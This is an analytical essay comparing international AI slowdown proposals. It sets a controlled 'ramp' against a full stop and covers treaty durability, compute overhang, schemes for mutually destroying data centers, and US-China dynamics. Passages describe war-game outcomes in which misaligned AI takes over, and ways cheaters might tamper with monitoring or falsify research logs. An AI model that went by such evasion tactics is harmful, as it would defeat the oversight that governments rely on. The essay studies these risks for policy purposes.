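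Limits on chips are still useful. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a cap on research compute also slows the discoveries that would make a fixed training limit obsolete. But it can't prevent every discovery that needs only a small computer.

Inspectors enforcing a ban on the research itself would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues add that the medium-sized training runs Plan S allows could provide evidence, because an unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. A group that kept its discovery off monitored machines would leave no such evidence.

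Plan A's publication rule can't expose an idea that a company keeps to itself either. But since most AI research stays legal, regulators can see how efficient published methods have become and recalculate how much a covert project could do with its hidden chips. Under a ban, they would make that calculation knowing much less about what was possible.

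## What happens if the agreement breaks down?

Eli Lifland estimates a 35 to 40% risk that an international deal to slow or pause AI would decline within five years. The deal could dissolve, or it could survive on paper while losing much of its effect, and he thinks these contribute about equally to the risk. His error bars are wide. If the risk is the same every year, his estimate implies a risk of 8 to 10% a year and 58 to 64% over ten years. At that rate, half of such deals would decline within seven or eight years, and fewer than one in ten would last for thirty. That is a serious problem for MIRI, which expects a halt may need to last for decades.

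The yearly risk could also fall with time. The AI Futures Project's side gives even odds that Plan A's deal will fail by 2040, about eleven years after it begins. Together with Lifland's estimate, this implies that a deal that lasts five years has only a 3 to 4% risk of failing each year after that.

Nuclear arms control has examples of both kinds of decline. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty was a "hollow shell" (Atlantic Council, 2026) for the next three years, and then it expired. It was the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles. It ended after Russia tested and then deployed a banned missile and the United States withdrew in 2019, according to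 New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace*.

Scher cites the US-Soviet agreements as useful precedents for a stop. The INF Treaty survived for more than thirty years and New START worked for about twelve, both longer than a typical deal would last at Lifland's rate. But a country that leaves an AI agreement may already have all the chips it needs, whereas one that leaves an arms treaty needs years to build new missiles.

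### Would a ramp's deal last longer?

Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because either deal may fail, and a ramp would have produced more useful work by then. He also guesses that a stop would fail sooner, because the better AI developed during a ramp could help governments enforce the agreement. In the scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, this help comes from lie detection. Once it works well on people, any government that cheats needs an excuse for refusing to prove its honesty.

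Lifland isn't confident about this, since new AI could also upset the balance between countries. If a deal were very unlikely to fail, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that good evidence of governments being able to make stable deals lasting decades would be a strong argument for something much more like Plan S.

The AI Futures Project has also run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China begin by wanting a deal like Plan A. In one, the players kept cutting the computing power for AI development but didn't make companies publish their research. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do much alignment research themselves, so after several years the players had learned little. Then a new administration took office and lifted the limits. Companies raced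 to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls that this happened roughly twice. A game run by the group that wrote the plan is weak evidence about real governments, but changes of president are common, and a ten-year deal would have to survive at least two US presidential elections.

Supporters of a stop think a ramp could weaken the deal. A ban on anything more capable than existing AI has an obvious boundary that everyone can recognize without negotiating it. Some people call this a Schelling fence, after the game theorist Thomas Schelling. One critic in the launch discussion argued that a ramp crosses this line and might weaken the agreement. After the first step, every new ceiling is one of many that the parties could have chosen, so a government that wants a slightly higher one can always argue for it. Cheating also becomes more tempting as AI gets closer to giving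 its owner a decisive advantage.

Both effects are plausible, but they probably come at different times. A ramp crosses the obvious line as soon as training restarts, while according to the review of the scenario, AI's ability to enforce the deal would be weak at first and grow later. A ramp agreement may therefore be most fragile in its first few years.

### When lost progress comes back

The end of an agreement is more dangerous if developers can quickly make up for lost time. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives two conditions for this. First, the limit has to end suddenly or developers have to evade it. Second, progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been without the limit. A limit can end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government drops it out of fear of a rival's progress.

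If progress resumes at its old pace when a two-year pause ends, AI stays two years behind where it would have been. If it catches up completely, developers get two years of progress almost at once. AI Impacts expects an outcome between these two. It imagines a company training a model in 2018 with as much computing power as GPT-4. The weaker that model would have been than GPT-4, the more progress depends on things other than computing power. Developers also learn from each generation of models, and better models bring in money and skilled staff. A pause interrupts all of this, which makes a full catch-up less likely.

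History has few examples of such a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a pause caused by something outside the technology and followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and 1963, while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. Then a jet-powered car broke the record, and the record rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend.

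The survey offers several possible reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people leave a field that might never recover, and the technology's inputs also improve more slowly because the ban reduces demand for them. One reader commented on AI Impacts that AI may be different, because its bottleneck could be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

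These reasons don't apply well to Plan A. Under the plan, companies stay in business and buy far more chips than before, and skilled people have good reason to remain. A deal that collapsed in a crisis between two governments might also leave no cautious regulations behind.

### A year of progress in two weeks

Tom Davidson's July 2026 critique of Plan A, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, centers on this problem. The title compares the new chips to fuel that people pile up while holding back a fire. Plan A restrains software just short of an intelligence explosion while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

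Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase by 2033 is two tenfold increases, so an explosion then would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. Four tenfold increases by 2040 would make it 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

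The factor of five is uncertain, and the uncertainty grows each time it multiplies. For a tenfold cut in research compute, the project's 80% interval for the slowdown runs from 3.5 to 8. If the same range applies to a tenfold increase, an explosion that would have taken a year shrinks as follows:

| Speedup from each tenfold increase in chips | If the deal fails in 2033 | If the deal fails in 2040 |
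|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 1 month | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps in research have to follow one another. If an experiment takes a week no matter how many chips a company has, and researchers need its result to plan the next one, ten such experiments take ten weeks. AI might find ways around many of these delays, but it would have to get around nearly all of them to compress a year of research into a day.

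Davidson's argument doesn't depend on the extreme figures, though. Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that by 2033 developers might be only a month away from superintelligence instead of a year. A month would still give governments very little time to understand the situation and agree on a response.

Algorithms would accumulate as well as chips. A country that left the deal could immediately start using all the published algorithms that regulators had judged too dangerous. The number of companies and countries with enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion would also grow during the 2030s.

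If one project could reach superintelligence within a week or two, the deal could weaken while it is still in force, because each government would worry that another might try it in secret and so would have a reason to go first. If the deal did collapse, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than the one Plan A was meant to prevent.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if a race in 2030 were already 99% likely to end in human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk would have been only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented a software-driven explosion, Plan A's chips could make that explosion possible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls such a shortage one of the strongest objections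 to the idea of such an explosion. People who expect a race to go fairly well therefore have the most reason to fear a failed Plan A.

### Mutual destruction of data centers

Plan A anticipates this problem and proposes arranging in advance a way to destroy the new chips, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed a looser form of deterrence, in which countries would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI.

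The United States would build its new data centers within China's reach, in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own within reach of the United States, in a country such as Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each country could stop sending its messages and seize or destroy the other's data centers. Each would then have roughly as many chips as before the deal, because it would have kept those earlier chips in storage out of the other's reach.

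Keeping the data centers abroad is meant to limit the violence. A missile strike on data centers in Virginia could easily start a world war, while destroying a site in Mongolia might kill few people. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the economic damage would be enormous by design. If it were small, a government might destroy data centers over a tariff dispute. He wants destruction to be a last resort against something even worse, such as a rival's secret intelligence explosion.

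Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation in time. In 2033, a third of the intelligence explosion could happen during a five-day delay, and in 2040 even a one-day delay could be too long. A country planning to cheat could tamper with the monitoring first, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. It could also keep copying its best models and discoveries to a safe place, so it would still have them after losing its data centers. Kokotajlo answers that companies would publish logs of their research in real time, so rivals and the public could notice a dangerous project almost at once. That would work well against a company that broke the rules openly, but less well against a government that had learned to falsify the logs.

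Even after a violation was discovered, destroying the cheating country's data centers might take too long. That country could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, and it could fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own sites. With more than two leading powers, the arrangement becomes much harder to design. If some European data centers were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither could destroy them all. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the others, and China and Europe might instead cheat together.

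Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to carry out its threat to destroy a cheater's data centers. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers by deterring attacks, but here the same fear would let the cheater succeed. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race.

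Joining the race might look better to China. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. The stored chips reflect the balance before the deal, with 80% belonging to the United States and 8% to China. Destruction would reduce China's computing power from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. The United States would have a stronger motive to carry out the threat, because it would regain a tenfold lead.

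Davidson argues that the two countries would also have to destroy most chip factories and robots, because these could soon rebuild the data centers. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to drop export controls on its chips, and he expects vastly greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the signal to act would be unclear. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, and each side knows that the other has radar. To detect an intelligence explosion, leaders would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Leaders might also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by having everyone's chips destroyed. Either government might also fear that an unstable leader on the other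 side would trigger the destruction for no good reason.

Kokotajlo accepts that the threat could fail. He describes a scenario in which a new American president favors AI, alignment research has made some real progress, and companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries aren't convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies. The United States goes ahead, and everyone else hopes for the best. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than a race today, because researchers and governments would have had several more years to prepare. The comparison is fair if those years produced good safety research. But it also depends on the other countries holding back because the risk is low, when they might be doing so only because they have so much to lose.

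Davidson suggests that countries could program highly reliable AI systems to destroy the data centers whenever they detected a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat believable even if leaders were unwilling to carry it out themselves. But governments would have to trust AI with a decision that could destroy much of the economy, possibly years before anyone had solved alignment, and a false alarm would trigger the same destruction as a real violation.

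The scheme spreads power more evenly than some alternatives. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, notes that it would let any one of a few powers shut down AI computing everywhere. He prefers this to a system that would let a few powers cut off their enemies while exempting themselves.

### Freezing the chips instead

Under Davidson's alternative, which reverses Plan A's choice, governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, developers would have only the chips they started with. Building more would take time, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer.

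This proposal is still a controlled ramp, so Davidson's critique counts against ramps that multiply chips, not against raising the ceiling in steps.

The alternative gives up the advantages that Plan A cites in favor of chips: models whose reasoning people can read, fewer discoveries leaking to covert projects, and progress that people can undo. Kokotajlo also suspects that new methods cause more of the misalignment risk than larger versions of familiar models do.

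He adds that safety may require much more computing power. If an alignment method needed ten times as much, developers with a fixed stock of chips could do only a tenth as much AI work, but a stock that grew tenfold within a year or two would soon make up the difference. A freeze would also slow the economic growth that gives countries a reason to stay in the deal.

Some of the leaks might be preventable. Like Larsen, Davidson would favor algorithms that work well only at large scale. He also suggests designing legal chips and software together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the first idea more plausible, because many past improvements in training language models helped more at larger scales. But it treats the same pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms won't work well while computing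 power keeps growing, which is what Plan A proposes.

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. He would start with software because it is easier to change course later. If governments found they couldn't trust the new kinds of models, they could allow more chips. If they began with chips and found they couldn't detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy data centers and factories that people had come to depend on. This is a good argument as long as the early software steps are small, since a software mistake can't be undone either. Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable and says he would be very happy with it.

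### What a stop would leave behind

A full stop can also build up an overhang, depending on what else stops besides the training of new models:

| | Chip production continues | Chip production stops |
|---|---|---|
| Research on algorithms continues | Both chips and untried methods accumulate | Untried methods accumulate |
| Research on algorithms stops | Chips accumulate | Very little accumulates |

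Plan S belongs in the lower left unless the United States and China use their option to cap chip production. If the number of chips doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years. By Davidson's rule, an intelligence explosion would then be about 11 times as fast, so a year of progress would take about a month. If a strict cap limited growth to 50% over those five years, the same progress would take about nine months. A failure would therefore be much less dangerous with the cap.

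Demand for chips would probably grow more slowly under a stop than under Plan A, because companies couldn't train larger models, though they could still buy chips to serve customers with existing ones. A long research ban would also drive researchers into other work, and AI Impacts' survey suggests that they would return more slowly than funding. Both effects would slow the restart. They would be much smaller after a short stop, since companies might keep their teams together and wait.

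The starting point matters as well as the speed. If a stop that began in late 2026 failed five years later, developers would begin with models from 2026 and have to repeat several generations of work before reaching top-expert-level AI. If Plan A failed during its long hold, they would already have AI that could do nearly all the research. They might also have much better safety methods, which is Lifland's reason for accepting the danger. Those methods would help only if developers in a race took the time to use them.

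Unlike Plan A, a full stop would include no prepared way to destroy a rival's chips if the agreement broke down. MIRI's draft requires a country to disable its large clusters before leaving, but a country that broke the agreement could ignore that requirement too. The other side would then have to accept the violation or attack data centers on its rival's soil. Governments could add foreign sites or shutdown codes to a stop, and because there would be few new chips to destroy, they would lose much less by carrying out the threat than under Plan A.

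AI Impacts advises governments to think about what will follow a ceiling before they impose it, and suggests that a ceiling that rises gradually may be better than one that ends all at once. For a full stop, this means agreeing in advance on a ramp to follow it. A ramp leaves less lost progress to catch up on, but Plan A shows that raising the ceiling doesn't prevent an overhang if chips grow much faster than the research the rules allow.

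### China in a renewed race

Davidson's other large worry is that Plan A would leave China in a much stronger position if the race resumed. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040. Because companies publish their methods, China also catches up in algorithms. If the deal fails and nobody destroys the data centers, China's industrial strength could help it win. If both sides destroy them, China returns to its old disadvantage in chips but keeps the algorithms, and probably the most advanced chip technology too.

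He thinks a Chinese victory could put a single dictator in control of the world. He still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the chance of that outcome, but he would like a version that preserved more of today's balance. Kokotajlo replies to such worries that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout the scenario. That is true, but a lead of less than two to one might not be enough against a country that can build factories and robots faster.

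This shift could help break the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writes that Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. Each year of the agreement would therefore shrink the United States' lead, and a president who expected the deal to fail anyway would have a reason to leave early.

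A stop would change the balance less than a controlled ramp, because it would ban most of the research that China could otherwise copy. If chip production continued, China could still narrow the gap in computing power by building faster than the United States. A cap that fixed each country's share of chips would prevent this, but China would have to accept being behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

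## Which could be agreed, and could a stop come first?

Neither the United States nor China was close to adopting Plan A or Plan S in late 2026, but their leaders had begun to talk about AI. The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Liu and Widder (2026) expected Presidents Trump and Xi to continue the discussion in Shenzhen in November (*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Much of the American debate was about whether companies should take the smaller step of slowing down at home.

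### Amodei's case against stopping

In the November essay that announced Anthropic's six-week training delay, Amodei rejects a stop because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. As an alternative to a stop, he proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit on using AI to build better AI and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

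Amodei is thinking mainly of medical benefits. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) suggested that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a ten-year halt would lead to the deaths of a great many people who could otherwise have been cured, and some of them would also die under a slow ramp. Plan S would keep existing models and allow narrow medical AI, but nobody knows how many of the cures depend on more capable general AI.

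Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a stop that also binds China, because China would then have to cheat to build advanced AI first.

Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day. He observes that Amodei never quite claims that domestic law would be enough, but hardly mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the United States probably needs an agreement to get that time. Amodei's law might provide enough time if alignment could be solved in a year or two, but if the work takes ten years, Amodei's fear of China would be a reason to negotiate with China.

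Some critics would accept only a full stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the November essay.

### Is a stop harder to win?

AI companies would give up more under a stop than under a ramp. Under Plan A, they accept inspections and limits but can keep selling better models. Under Plan S, they would have little to sell except their existing models, and investors who had paid for future ones could lose a great deal of money. Companies would therefore have good reason to fight a stop harder. A ramp also gives other countries incentives to join, such as new models and a share of the wealth from them, while a stop mainly offers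 them safety.

Some people also fear that a stop would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In this account, AI progress depends on enormous investment, and a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little money or interest. Only slow improvements in chips would then advance the technology.

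Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. AI Impacts' survey of other technologies suggests that wolajacy may be right that a restart would be slow. But if chips keep improving, restarting gets cheaper every year, so a permanent end to AI development seems unlikely even on wolajacy's assumptions.

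A stop has political advantages too. Most voters can understand the rule "Train nothing more capable than what exists today", whereas under a ramp they would have to trust officials who judge safety cases. A stop would also appeal more to people who are wary of technology, because Plan A involves automating large parts of the economy before anyone has shown that AI can be trusted. A ramp may have little appeal for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI. In an online debate between supporters of the two plans, one supporter of Plan A thought a stop was probably a little harder to achieve, but wasn't sure.

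A supporter of a stop argued in the same debate that no one expects governments to jump straight to either plan. Governments would start with whatever cooperation they could get and build on it. Once they had carried out all of Plan A, a stop would be only two or three steps further, which shouldn't seem impossible by then. The supporter suspected that others were comparing a clumsy campaign for a stop with a skillful one for Plan A.

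The argument is strongest for monitoring and enforcement, since both plans need governments to find the chips, inspect data centers and restrict research. It is weaker for political support, because companies might accept these controls in order to keep developing AI, then withdraw their support when governments use the controls to stop them. Still, Plan A opens with a year in which nobody may train new models. Anyone who can get Plan A agreed can therefore get a short stop agreed, at least if it comes with a promise to restart.

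### How much the US can slow down alone

An agreement would be less urgent if the United States could safely slow down without one. Parrack argued in October that it can, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. Other estimates vary. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, gives a ratio of about seven and puts American companies six to nine months ahead.

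A leading US company's compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart is smaller, about 3.5 to one. Parrack estimates that this makes its research 1.9 times as fast. If both companies devote the same share of their chips to research, the American company could cut its research compute by a factor of 3.5 and still keep up. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 19%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would use up almost all of that advantage. At 15%, the company would progress at about 90% of its rival's pace.

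The United States could put the chips it saved to other uses. Suppose China spends half its computing power on research and one American company matches it. The United States then has 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each match China's research, the United States still has 15 times as much left. Parrack suggests this would be enough to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker China could field, with many more AI workers left for the rest of the economy.

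All this supports slowing down, but it doesn't support a long stop by the United States alone. If the United States is L months ahead and then progresses at a fraction s of China's pace, China catches up after

time = L ÷ (1 − s)

| US progress compared with China's | Time until China catches up from 6 months behind | Time until China catches up from 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None (full stop) | 6 months | 9 months |
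| 50% as fast | 1 year | 18 months |
| 90% as fast | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| Equally fast | Never | Never |

The formula assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on what American companies do. But *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal, so the lead might last longer than the table shows. Parrack adds that theft could wipe out the lead overnight in any case, and that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security.

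Parrack considers three ways the argument might fail. First, China might pool its chips when the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company to match the best American companies. If the leading US company had a fifth of America's chips (an illustrative share), it would have only 1.8 times as many as a pooled Chinese project. Using Parrack's relation between chips and speed, its research would be about 1.35 times as fast as the Chinese project's, which leaves much less room for slowing down.

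Second, export controls might fail. A slowdown gives China more time to buy, smuggle or manufacture chips, so the United States might have to slow down less each year to stay ahead. Third, the United States might lose its lead by accident, since it can't see the best models inside Chinese companies. Regulators could loosen a cap if they noticed either problem.

Fear of China could also be exaggerated. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares it to the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States, and argues that people who expect a slowdown to let China win misread what Beijing can do. Amodei now seems fairly close to this position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes him as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an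 advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei can therefore support a slowdown at home and still oppose a stop.

### What China would accept

The advantage that makes a slowdown safe for the United States could make an agreement unattractive to China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

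A full stop could keep China behind the United States. Under Plan S, each country keeps the models it had when the ban began, so Chinese companies would remain several months behind and have far fewer chips to run their models on. Negotiators could let China train models up to the best American level before the ban, or give it access to American models. Plan A already lets China catch up, which should make it easier for Beijing to accept but harder for Washington.

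China might still accept a freeze if it expected to lose a race, since staying several months behind forever is much better than watching a rival reach superintelligence first. By the same reasoning, the United States could agree to give up some of its lead under Plan A. In the online debate, one supporter of that plan thought a superintelligence run by China would be worse than one run by a democracy, but would make concessions to China to make it more likely that people could control AI at all. People who think a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as an AI takeover won't make those concessions.

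### The politics of different brakes

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls a pause a "blunder" because AI development would later resume in a worse position. He wants governments to be able to slow AI down when they need to, and describes three ways to do it. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, such as computing power. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they go further. Speed limits cap how much progress can happen in a given time. He thinks a lasting policy would combine all three, in sequence.

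Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, and because companies can use the freed chips to serve customers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that his company might move computing power from research to running its products. The investor David Sacks, who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself, has similarly argued for spending less on research and more on products. But Leicht warns that these limits seem fairly easy to game, and that most ways of pacing AI are almost unworkable today.

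Someone can want slower progress and still oppose strict safety rules. Leicht argues that a slower pace could help the industry. If AI advances too quickly, frightened politicians may take control of it from the companies, so enthusiasts might accept a mild slowdown to avoid a much harsher one. A ramp could therefore gain some allies who would never support a stop. Supporters of Plan A might lose some of those allies if they began with safety gates, which involve stricter standards, and might do better to start with limits on research compute.

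A crisis could change which comes first. Leicht expects politicians to become alarmed about the speed of AI progress sooner or later, and thinks the White House and Congress could soon be willing to limit it whether or not China agrees. If nobody has prepared a clever method by then, he expects them to use a blunt one. They might shut down a company or two, ban the release of new models or order companies to use all their chips to serve customers.

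Several of these measures would come close to a stop inside the United States. A stop may therefore be harder to achieve than a ramp in ordinary times but easier in an emergency, because officials can impose it without deciding what is safe. After a hurried stop, they would still have to build the inspections and rules that a lasting regime needs. Without an agreement, China would soon start to catch up, leaving officials only a few months to do this.

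### Pausing before the negotiations

The AI Futures Project now recommends starting with a pause on purpose. In *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes before any serious regulation inside the United States. By August, the project thought it might be better to begin at home and expand the rules later. Lifland's December reply to Amodei gives a more definite sequence:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.
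2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as Plan A or Plan S.
3. Resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens. Then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down as well.

The third step is Plan B. The first step is much stronger than Anthropic's delay because it pauses the research itself. That makes it a more believable signal to China, but the United States would lose some of its lead for every month the talks lasted.

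China could try to use this by negotiating slowly until it had caught up. That would be risky, because the United States would still have far more chips. If Parrack is right about research speeds, an American company whose Chinese rival had caught up could regain a six-month lead after about seven months of unrestricted work. The threat to resume is therefore fairly believable, but carrying it out would restart the race that the pause was meant to prevent.

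Somebody would also have to decide when the talks had failed. Companies losing money during the pause would want to declare failure early, and supporters of a stop would always see a reason to keep talking. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) discusses the same difficulty for a pause by one company, which would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause didn't lead others to stop too. Irving thinks this is a good plan but warns that a conditional promise isn't always easier to get than an unconditional one, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do.

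People who agree on the first two steps may disagree on the third. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Scott Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. But Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander opposes a campaign to make companies stop even if their rivals don't. If neither kind of pause is possible, Alexander would rather have careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety at the last moment, much as in Plan C.

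Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that this fallback amounts to racing. He argues that careful companies and open nationalists end up with the same policy, because both believe they are the good side and must build powerful AI before someone worse does. Lifland's fallback is more cautious, since the US government would hold companies to the slowest pace that kept them ahead. But the objection still applies if China is close behind, because that pace is then nearly a race. A large advantage in chips would let the government choose a slower pace.

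### Do the plans converge?

If a pause led to negotiations, governments would eventually have to choose between Plan A and Plan S. Some people doubt that the choice matters much. In the online debate, a supporter of a stop pointed out that MIRI also wants people to build superintelligence one day, and that the international body in its treaty could change the rules once developers had credible safety cases. This person thought Plan A had no more of an exit plan than MIRI's treaty, and preferred to leave the details to future officials who would know more.

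A supporter of Plan A replied that if the body started approving AI development, the world would basically be back in Plan A. On this view, a stop would come first and a ramp would follow once approvals began. The two sides could then sign the same first agreement and argue later about when to end the stop.

But they would probably end the stop at very different times, because they disagree about how good a safety case must be. The supporter of Plan A thinks confinement can be enough for the next steps, while MIRI wants an established consensus that alignment methods will work on superintelligence. Training might resume after a year or two under Plan A's standard but stay banned for decades under MIRI's.

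Supporters of a long stop see those decades as its main benefit, because researchers and governments could work without new and more dangerous models arriving. The supporter of Plan A complained that MIRI's treaty would slow practical safety research on systems like today's, so the stop might not produce the safety cases that are supposed to end it.

A long stop would also break the AI companies' momentum. wolajacy counts this as a disaster, but it could make it easier for regulators to resist pressure from the industry. Under Plan A, companies with enormous amounts to gain would push for every increase in the ceiling. After twenty years without new frontier models, the industry would probably be smaller and have less influence over the decision to restart, an effect that a one-year pause wouldn't have.

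Supporters of a ramp sometimes object that a thirty-year stop followed by a rapid climb would be worse than a smooth climb. The supporter of a stop agreed, but said that governments able to choose the pace could still choose a slow climb after thirty years. That is true only if they still control the pace by then, which the supporter of Plan A doubted, mainly because agreements often broke down in the project's war games.

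The supporter of Plan A also argued that only someone very pessimistic about current alignment methods should give up a ramp, since a few extra years already improve the odds substantially. This argument would be strong if a stop ruled out a ramp forever. But if a stop can turn into a ramp later, someone only moderately pessimistic may also prefer to stop first, if the agreement is likely to last and the years of waiting produce useful work.

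Two governments could put off part of this dispute by agreeing on a pause and a date to review it. They would still have to decide what happens if they disagree at the review. If the pause continues unless both vote to end it, either one can turn it into a long stop. If it expires unless both vote to extend it, either one can restart development, even if no safety case has persuaded the other.
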